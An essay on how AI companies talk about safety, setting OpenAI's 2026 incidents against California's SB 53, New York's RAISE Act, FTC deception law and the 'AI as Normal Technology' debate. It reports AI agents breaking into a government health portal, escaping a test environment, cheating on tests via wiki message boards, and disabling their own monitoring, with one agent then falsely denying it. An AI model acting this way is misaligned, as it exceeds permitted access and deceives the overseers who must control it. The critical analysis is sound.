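Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence. Sentences that promise a near-utopian future or dismiss a concern count towards the doctrine, while those that acknowledge a risk or propose a non-technical solution count against it. He gave some kinds of sentence double weight and calculated two totals per 1,000 words for each text, *P* for the doctrine and *A* against it. A text's adherence is *P* − *A*. Its balance is the smaller total divided by *P* + *A*, which ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even split. For example, a text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33.

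The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the executives differed widely. Both of Andreessen's essays were one-sidedly in favour, while Amodei's prepared remarks for a 2023 summit were strongly against. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Ten texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the claim that technology drives progress.

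In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in a way that supported the doctrine. The exception was Andreessen, who admitted no risks in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina calls the move from a risk to a technical fix "particularly insidious" because repeating it makes more technology seem like the natural answer to any harm technology causes.

This result is partly due to his scoring method. Suppose a car maker publishes a 1,000-word article admitting that its brakes fail in heavy rain and announcing that it has redesigned them. The admission scores 1 against the doctrine and the redesign scores 2 in favour, so the article is classed as techno-supremacist. Refuting a concern also counts in favour, even if the concern was mistaken.

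The pattern is also too common for readers to learn much from it. It appeared in Amodei's 2023 remarks, which were among the texts that scored most strongly against the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina had no comparison group of campaigners, who also tend to name a danger and immediately propose their own remedy, usually a law. He describes his scores as rough guides for closer reading and acknowledges that he didn't measure the texts' effects on readers.

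### When a technical fix is a fair answer

A company that builds AI should propose technical fixes, since it is better placed than almost anyone to make them. Alignment is also largely a technical problem that legislation alone cannot solve. A company that admits a risk and offers technology as the answer is therefore not manipulating readers, provided they can tell how far along the technology is.

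The pattern becomes misleading when a writer treats a fix that doesn't exist yet as though it were on its way. One way to detect this is to check whether the writer says what should happen if the fix fails. The car maker could recall its cars. Altman's essay doesn't say what should happen if nobody solves alignment. Under the policy that Amodei described in 2023, Anthropic said it would hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Voluntary promises are weak because companies can revise them, as Anthropic has since done, but readers in 2023 could at least see what it was promising.

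OpenAI's leaders now call for policy measures as well as technical ones. In an essay on OpenAI's alignment research blog, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for international coordination and stronger safeguards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. But OpenAI's president has been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, so legislators would be wise to ask which bill the company has in mind.

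### OpenAI's record in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that mentions "our internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements." OpenAI's practices may well do so, but if the law requires little, a company can exceed it without being very safe.

Four days earlier, OpenAI's agents had made their first successful edit to a German wiki. The agents used sites like this one as message boards, and CTech, citing Reuters, reports that they were cheating in tests. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting it. Backup pages then appeared. According to SiliconANGLE, the editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the site. OpenAI officials knew all this weeks before the public did and said nothing.

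The company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question," to discuss in research publications. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. This explains the company's silence more than it justifies it, since the moderator who was deleting the pages faced a practical problem.

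OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, concerns a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff observed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" and paused access. They built new tests and added monitoring before restoring some access. The account is fairly frank, and pausing was sensible. Oddly, it concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment," the practice of putting AI into use gradually and learning from the results. OpenAI would presumably have drawn the same conclusion if nothing had gone wrong. Gradual use did catch the failures, but only because the company's earlier tests had missed them, which a less optimistic account would have put first.

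The breach of Australia's Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, was more serious because the victim was a government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards usual in public models, broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company told the Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

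OpenAI's email about the "security vulnerability" begins by explaining that an OpenAI model "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions." The next sentence says more plainly that the model read internal files and created one of its own. OpenAI added that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and the government later said the same. The email was accurate about what the agent did, but someone skimming its opening could mistake a break-in for a researcher's helpful report of a flaw.

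Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long." In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do, so he may have thought the delay was shorter than it was. OpenAI said publicly that "our models took actions we did not intend." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that active verbs can suggest that an AI system is acting intentionally. Here they also make the company's role less prominent. OpenAI could have written, "We ran an agent without the usual safeguards, and it broke into a government website."

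ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two more cases, from early October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but also that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. It presumably meant that the agents were trying too hard to finish their work, not trying to escape oversight. The word "benign" can suggest a tested diagnosis, but OpenAI was still investigating. It wrote more bluntly that one agent then "falsely claimed" not to have removed the monitor. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not consider these incidents its most severe.

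Much also counts in OpenAI's favour. In September it set up a framework for disclosing misalignment and published the first six reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The phrase "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026), could cover anything from a typing error to a cyberattack. But OpenAI doesn't always choose mild words. By 16 October it had published 19 cases and rated two of the newest "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), though it had taken months to discover or disclose those two.

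OpenAI began publishing these reports only after journalists had exposed the wiki incident, so outside pressure probably played a part. Even so, a company that cared only about looking safe would not have published 19 examples of its agents misbehaving. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving a model is a bigger sacrifice than risking its reputation, and sacrifices like this make a company's later assurances easier to believe.

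### Safety-washing and ordinary optimism

Safety-washing means claiming more safety than one's conduct supports, much as greenwashing means claiming to be greener than one is. It differs from optimism, which is a hopeful belief about how things will turn out. If the head of an airline says that flying will be twice as safe in ten years, she is being optimistic and may be wrong. If she says that her mechanics inspect every plane before take-off when they skip one in five, she is safety-washing, even if none of the planes crashes. Her claim about inspections can be checked against the maintenance log alone, whereas checking her forecast requires evidence about the future of aviation.

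*The Gentle Singularity* is mostly optimism rather than safety-washing, because Altman says little in it about what OpenAI does. He comes closest to safety-washing near the end, where he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit." He means the path to superintelligence, but a reader could easily think he means that OpenAI understands the dangers along it. Thirteen months later, OpenAI described failures that it had not anticipated in its tests.

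OpenAI's remark about exceeding what the law requires is a claim about conduct, so whether it is safety-washing depends on what the practices are and whether staff follow them. The company's silence about the wiki and Medicare was bad conduct but not safety-washing in itself, because it made no claim. It would have become safety-washing if OpenAI had boasted of its openness in the meantime. OpenAI now promises to disclose incidents, so outsiders can compare that promise with how quickly it reports the next one. A false promise might also bring legal trouble.

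OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that the company tests models before releasing them and acts on the results. It is much weaker evidence about the agents OpenAI runs internally, and it was internal agents that broke into the Medicare portal and weakened the monitoring. If OpenAI cited the decision as proof that its AI was under control, it would be claiming more than its conduct supports.

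### Sincere reassurance about beef

The history of BSE, or "mad cow disease," in Britain shows that sincere reassurance can be wrong. After the disease spread among British cattle in the late 1980s, ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

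The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials believed that the risk to people was remote, and they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that their campaign of reassurance went too far. In 1989 expert advisers had reported that the risk was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Officials kept citing their report as though it had settled the matter. The safety of beef also depended on slaughterhouses removing the most dangerous offal, and inspectors found in 1995 that many weren't doing it properly.

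These officials were manipulators by Hanna's standard, because the confidence they inspired was unjustified, but not by Noggle's. They were right that the risk was small. The deaths numbered 178 in a population of nearly 60 million, or about 1 in 330,000, and some scientists' early forecasts turned out to be far too high. But the officials were wrong to sound certain. People who had heard for years that beef was safe felt betrayed when they learned that it might not have been, and trusted the government's later statements about risk less.

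The head of an AI company who sincerely says that everything is under control could do the same kind of damage. She has a stronger motive than most of those officials had, because she is selling the product. She also has less excuse for not knowing, because AI agents leave records, while the human form of BSE takes years to appear. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records within eight weeks.

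### The five questions

*The Gentle Singularity* is misleadingly incomplete because Altman leaves out the possibility of losing control of AI. OpenAI's wording about the Medicare breach is incomplete to a lesser degree because it plays down the company's part. Pichai's sentence about successful policy is too vague to be false.

Altman's hopes for medicine and science fit the evidence better than his calm about how people will achieve them. That calm was excessive when he wrote the essay and looks worse after the events of 2026, though those events don't justify terror either. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had not been behind "a particularly high fence." He was worried because the AI agent had bypassed that protection without being told to.

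None of these speakers hides who he is, but readers may still question their aims. thezvi finds it hard not to read parts of Altman's essay as a request to be left unregulated. If that was his purpose, Altman didn't say so. But he also writes that society has to set broad limits on how people use AI, and in September 2026 he was among the company heads who pleaded with the United Nations to regulate AI. That makes a hidden campaign against regulation less plausible.

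The statements put almost no pressure on people who disagree. Altman says the sooner the world starts a conversation about limits, the better, and he doesn't insult anyone who wants stricter limits than he does.

Developers' statements do worst at giving reasons that the audience can check. A reader can look up how much electricity a query uses, but not whether OpenAI's agents are under control. In August the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked the company for the logs of the incidents it had disclosed in July. OpenAI replied on the 31st by pointing to a technical presentation it had given at a security conference, but didn't release the logs. Casar called the reply insufficient and said it revealed "significant security errors." OpenAI has been more open with specialists. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to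 get round its internal monitoring for misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities. This result isn't reassuring, but the public can learn more from it about whether OpenAI can control its agents than from anything in Altman's essay.

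## Laws against misleading safety statements

A court or a regulator can make OpenAI hand over its logs, though members of the public can't. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from large AI developers that mislead people about catastrophic risk, and a much older federal law prohibits deceiving consumers. Both laws apply to companies, while campaigners on either side can say almost anything about AI.

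### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they must not mislead people about whether they are following it.

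The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A company that lied about whether its chatbot gave teenagers dangerous advice would not break this rule, though it might break others. The Act doesn't define "materially," so a court would have to decide how much a false statement has to matter.

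A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances." Suppose the head of a company sincerely says that no model can escape its test environment, but has never asked whether anyone checked. Noggle would not call her a manipulator, but she would still have trouble claiming the exemption, because her belief wasn't reasonable. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exemption among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

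The fine depends on severity, up to a maximum that is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just big enough to count as large. Smaller frontier developers can break the rule about catastrophic risk without facing this fine, which applies only to large developers.

The rule covers more than advertisements, and it applies to false alarms as well as false reassurance. If Anthropic had made up the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos to attract customers, it could have broken the same rule as a company that hid such abilities.

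A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is safer than a statement that a court might find misleading. This worry is reasonable for interviews and essays, which are voluntary, but less so for official documents, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The Act also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A tester could therefore report her company for publishing the opposite of what she found. A charge of deception usually needs internal evidence, and employees like her are the most likely source of it.

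Companies can still withhold a lot of information. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the Hugging Face hack fell outside the rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

### New York's RAISE Act

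New York has passed a similar rule in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely follows SB 53 in many respects. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

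According to the National Law Review's summary, an earlier version of the Act forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements in documents that the Act required. It did not cover careless statements or those made elsewhere, such as in interviews. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the final Act's rules for all frontier developers, including smaller ones, whose models are available in New York.

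### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with this rating, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

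OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance." It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and said its tests and its own experts indicated that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

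The second complaint, in September, is simpler. In the governance framework it published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on the three major releases that followed, the last of them GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach and under which it had published evaluations of the models. The Midas Project answers that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

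OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would be only a partial defence, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, and of their results.

Both complaints are mainly about broken promises, which the Act punishes separately from false statements. But "confident in our compliance" is also a statement, and if the Midas Project is right, it may be misleading. OpenAI would then need the good-faith exemption. Its claim to the exemption is stronger in February, when people could honestly disagree about the wording, than in September, when anyone could see that the tiers were missing.

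The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under the Act. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even a successful case might lead companies to promise less, because "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A developer can rewrite an inconvenient framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

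### The federal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement to Congress.

1. The seller makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was actually fooled. An omission counts if it makes what the seller did say misleading.
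2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The FTC considers the overall impression, so accurate small print may not rescue a false headline. A baker isn't liable because a few people think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but misleading a significant minority of reasonable people is enough.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety, though a company can offer evidence against the presumption.

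Suppose a company sells AI agents to hospitals. It writes in its brochure, "Safety is at our core." It also writes, "Before release, we tested this agent for 30 days on a network with no connection to the internet." In fact, the agent found a way online on the third day.

The slogan is clearly material, since hospitals care about safety, but it fails an earlier test because it is hard to say what fact would make it false. Even the size of the company's safety team wouldn't show whether its work was careful. The FTC also generally doesn't pursue "puffing," exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and reasonable buyers are used to seeing slogans like this in brochures.

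The claim about the network is false. A hospital would reasonably believe it and might well choose the product because of it, so all three elements are present. The engineers' belief that the network was sealed doesn't excuse the company, because intent isn't one of the elements. The FTC also regards an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it. If nobody had checked the network, the claim would be deceptive even if the agent had stayed inside.

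Even a slogan can be legally deceptive. The FTC rejected the defence that "electronic miracle" was puffery for a television antenna, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations more believable. "Safety is at our core" could have the same effect if the brochure printed it above a false test result. An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it. But a cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to keep the slogan and delete the sentence about the network, which would leave hospitals with no claim to check.

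The invented claim has a real counterpart. In a multistate letter of 4 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure or isolated before an agent escaped and reached the internet. If OpenAI made that claim to customers, it was specific enough to be proved false. OpenAI could still argue that the claim wasn't material, because someone choosing a chatbot to help with letters may not care where the company tests its unreleased models. SB 53 avoids this difficulty because a violation doesn't require a customer.

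### The FTC's investigation and the states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC also wants the companies' marketing materials, which it would need to compare what they told customers with what they knew.

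On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name them. That is the latest step made public. The FTC is still collecting evidence, which may or may not lead to a lawsuit, and the subpoenas are not a finding that either company deceived anybody.

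Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this, though OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena on the same day. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Ferguson may have good reasons to investigate, but his close ties to the White House will make that harder to believe for companies that have quarrelled with the administration.

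On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by assuring people that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The state still has to prove these allegations. "Constant oversight" is a much riskier phrase than "safety is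 at our core," because it can be checked against logs. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so it isn't clear that the case is a first test of SB 53's rule on false statements.

### Why advocates have more freedom than sellers

If a shampoo company had hired the mothers on Instagram and told them to hide the fact, the FTC could have acted. It probably can't do much about a group that pays them to discuss AI policy. The FTC's (2016) policy on advertisements that look like something else covers only "commercial speech the Commission has authority to regulate." The website's claim that SB 1047 would let China take the lead and a campaigner's claim that AI will kill your children unless Congress acts are both arguments about legislation. They don't have to satisfy the FTC's test because they aren't selling a product.

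The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech much more strongly than advertising. In 1976 the Supreme Court gave two reasons for treating advertising differently. Sellers can usually check claims about their own products more easily than a newspaper can check a claim about politics. They are also unlikely to stop advertising because of a sensible rule, since they need the sales. A volunteer who feared a fine for a wrong forecast, however, might stop campaigning. In 1980 the court added that misleading advertising has no constitutional protection.

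Courts also distrust officials to judge whether political claims are true. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal, and federal appeals courts later struck down state laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota and Ohio. If the FTC could punish false political claims about AI, an administration that wanted faster development could pursue people who warn of extinction, and the next one could pursue Andreessen for calling delay a form of murder. The usual remedy for a bad political argument is a reply, and both sides of the AI debate have plenty of money to publish their replies.

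This freedom leaves voters with less protection than shampoo buyers, although a misleading claim about a safety law may do far more harm. It is also hard to tell when a company's statements about policy count as commercial speech. The FTC still refers to a 1988 case about R. J. Reynolds, which had bought newspaper space for what looked like an editorial questioning the evidence that smoking causes heart disease. The FTC decided that an advertisement in that form could still be commercial speech. An essay by Altman about superintelligence is less like an advertisement, since he doesn't ask readers to buy anything in particular, but he runs a company that sells AI.

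SB 53 covers an OpenAI essay if it makes a materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that this restricts its speech on a public question. It might well win if the claim was a prediction about the 2030s, but a false account of last month's safety test would be much harder to defend.

### Deception and manipulation

The FTC's test and SB 53 cover only some of the faults that can make a message manipulative.

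| Question | FTC's deception test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleadingly incomplete? | Covered, if it matters to customers | Covered, if it concerns catastrophic risk or a large developer's framework |
| Does the emotion fit? | Not covered, unless the message also misleads | Not covered, unless the message also misleads |
| Source or aim hidden? | Covered for disguised advertisements | Not covered |
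| Penalises dissent? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reasons the audience can check? | Advertisers need a reasonable basis for objective claims | Large developers must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments |

Neither rule prohibits calling a worried engineer a doomer in front of her colleagues or making a legislator feel like a murderer. Some commercial pressure may break the separate federal ban on unfair practices, but that ban doesn't cover political scorn. Gorin's doctor manipulated his patient on the covert influence account, but he would probably pass the deception test even if he were selling something, because his figure was true and she could have worked out the other one.

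A company can also violate the law against deception without manipulating its customers. If it honestly but wrongly tells hospitals that it tested an agent offline, the FTC can act, although on Noggle's view the company hasn't manipulated them. The law here is closer to Hanna's objective standard. This standard suits a regulator because an unsafe agent puts a hospital in the same danger whatever the seller believed.

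## "AI as Normal Technology" and reassurance by argument

The FTC has no authority over academics who tell the public not to fear superintelligence, so the main check on them is whether others can find the faults in their arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made their arguments fairly easy to check. They set out their case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and have been answering critics since.

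"AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, and warns that it could increase inequality and make mass surveillance easier. The paper tries to reduce a different fear, that a superintelligence will escape human control. It argues that people can stay in charge of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

### Capability, adoption and control

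"AI as Normal Technology" starts from the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and individuals and firms adopt the products. Whole industries then reorganise around the technology, a process known as diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices to benefit from it. Generative AI showed a similar pattern in August 2024, when about 40 per cent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

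Several things slow adoption, including the danger of mistakes. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Safety also limits how fast AI can learn by trial and error. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them practise freely on public roads. And much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI can't read it.

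Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining power than try to make sure it uses power well. Most people who fear superintelligence take the second approach, because they tend to assume that a capable enough AI will gain power whatever anyone does. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods from other branches of engineering, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege," which means giving a program only the access it needs. They expect market forces to encourage such precautions. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which took more risks and lost its licence.

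In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot this literal-minded might steal the first box of paperclips it was sent to buy, and its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero.

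"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm from AI instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Some of the proposed measures should help regardless of who is right about superintelligence, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better tools for defending computer networks. Encouraging open models is riskier, and the paper itself says that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper opposes licences for building powerful AI because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and because a world that relies on a few companies' models is vulnerable if one of those models fails.

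### Replies and concessions

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the group that later modelled Anthropic's six-week delay. Its members expect AI to begin improving itself rapidly within 2 to 10 years. They argue that the most eager adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked instead at the most cautious, such as hospitals buying sepsis software. Doctors started using ChatGPT before their hospitals approved it, and in one study 76 per cent used it for clinical decisions. The most eager adopters are the AI companies, which can use each model to help build the next. If that process becomes fast enough, it won't matter much that factories are slow to reorganise.

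The group also doubts that the two decades spent on self-driving cars reveal any fixed limit. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and a machine that learned as efficiently wouldn't need two decades. On speculative risk, the group recalls early March 2020, when some people dismissed the risk of a Covid pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of suggesting that when you are uncertain enough, "you should act as if you're certain that it's safe." The accusation is a little unfair, because they recommend resilience, which is a form of preparation, partly as protection against misaligned AI.

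Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, thinks their policies may be right but sees a gap in their reasoning, because AI's effects could arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered the AI Futures Project in September 2025, in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that an AI can't remove obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving institutions by improving its own design. They also dispute the evidence about doctors' use of AI. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. That is so far below the other survey's 76 per cent that the two must have measured different things.

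In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan made this concession more prominently in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, and added that he wasn't losing sleep over the possibility. The two sides therefore largely agree on which event would most damage the thesis, but disagree about how likely it is and how much it would change.

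In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that AI would change the job market slowly but objected that its other dangers weren't normal, since AI might help people hack computers or make biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so slow adoption doesn't protect against hackers. They rely instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and point out that software has for years been better than people at finding some security flaws, which has mostly helped defenders.

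"AI as Normal Technology" still predicts real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids, and it describes the American government's work on resilience as underwhelming. Its reassurance is therefore conditional. The dangers are manageable if governments do a lot of work, and by the paper's own account they have not done most of it.

### The predictions after 2026

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and the job figures so far are consistent with it. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) compares knowledge work to a sandwich. AI speeds up the filling, which is carrying out the task, but people still have to decide what to make and deliver the result. Software is a hard test of this idea because, as they say in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it has very few regulatory barriers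 to slow AI down. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. But twenty months of undramatic figures is too short a record to confirm a prediction about decades.

Narayanan's emphasis has shifted. In the abstract for a May talk, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), he calls the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labour "worth taking seriously." Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely enough. The 2025 essay had already allowed that AI might one day do everything people do at work now, so this is not quite a reversal. Forecasters on the other side have revised their views too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed back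 their dates for AGI during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

The 2025 essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, professionals led the best bots by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but the bots wouldn't have to improve much more to refute it.

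Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't contradict their prediction as worded. But they based it on the belief that people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, and that belief now looks wrong.

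Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control has fared worst. They wrote in the guide that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They also expected organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and they thought AI's risks came mainly from deployment, not development. Yet the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, and the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were failures of ordinary security, which they want companies to improve, and that nothing catastrophic followed. But a leading company failed to keep its agents under control despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

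The evidence on recursive self-improvement is mixed. METR calculated in November that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. The calculation doesn't show how much of that progress was due to AI. In an August essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

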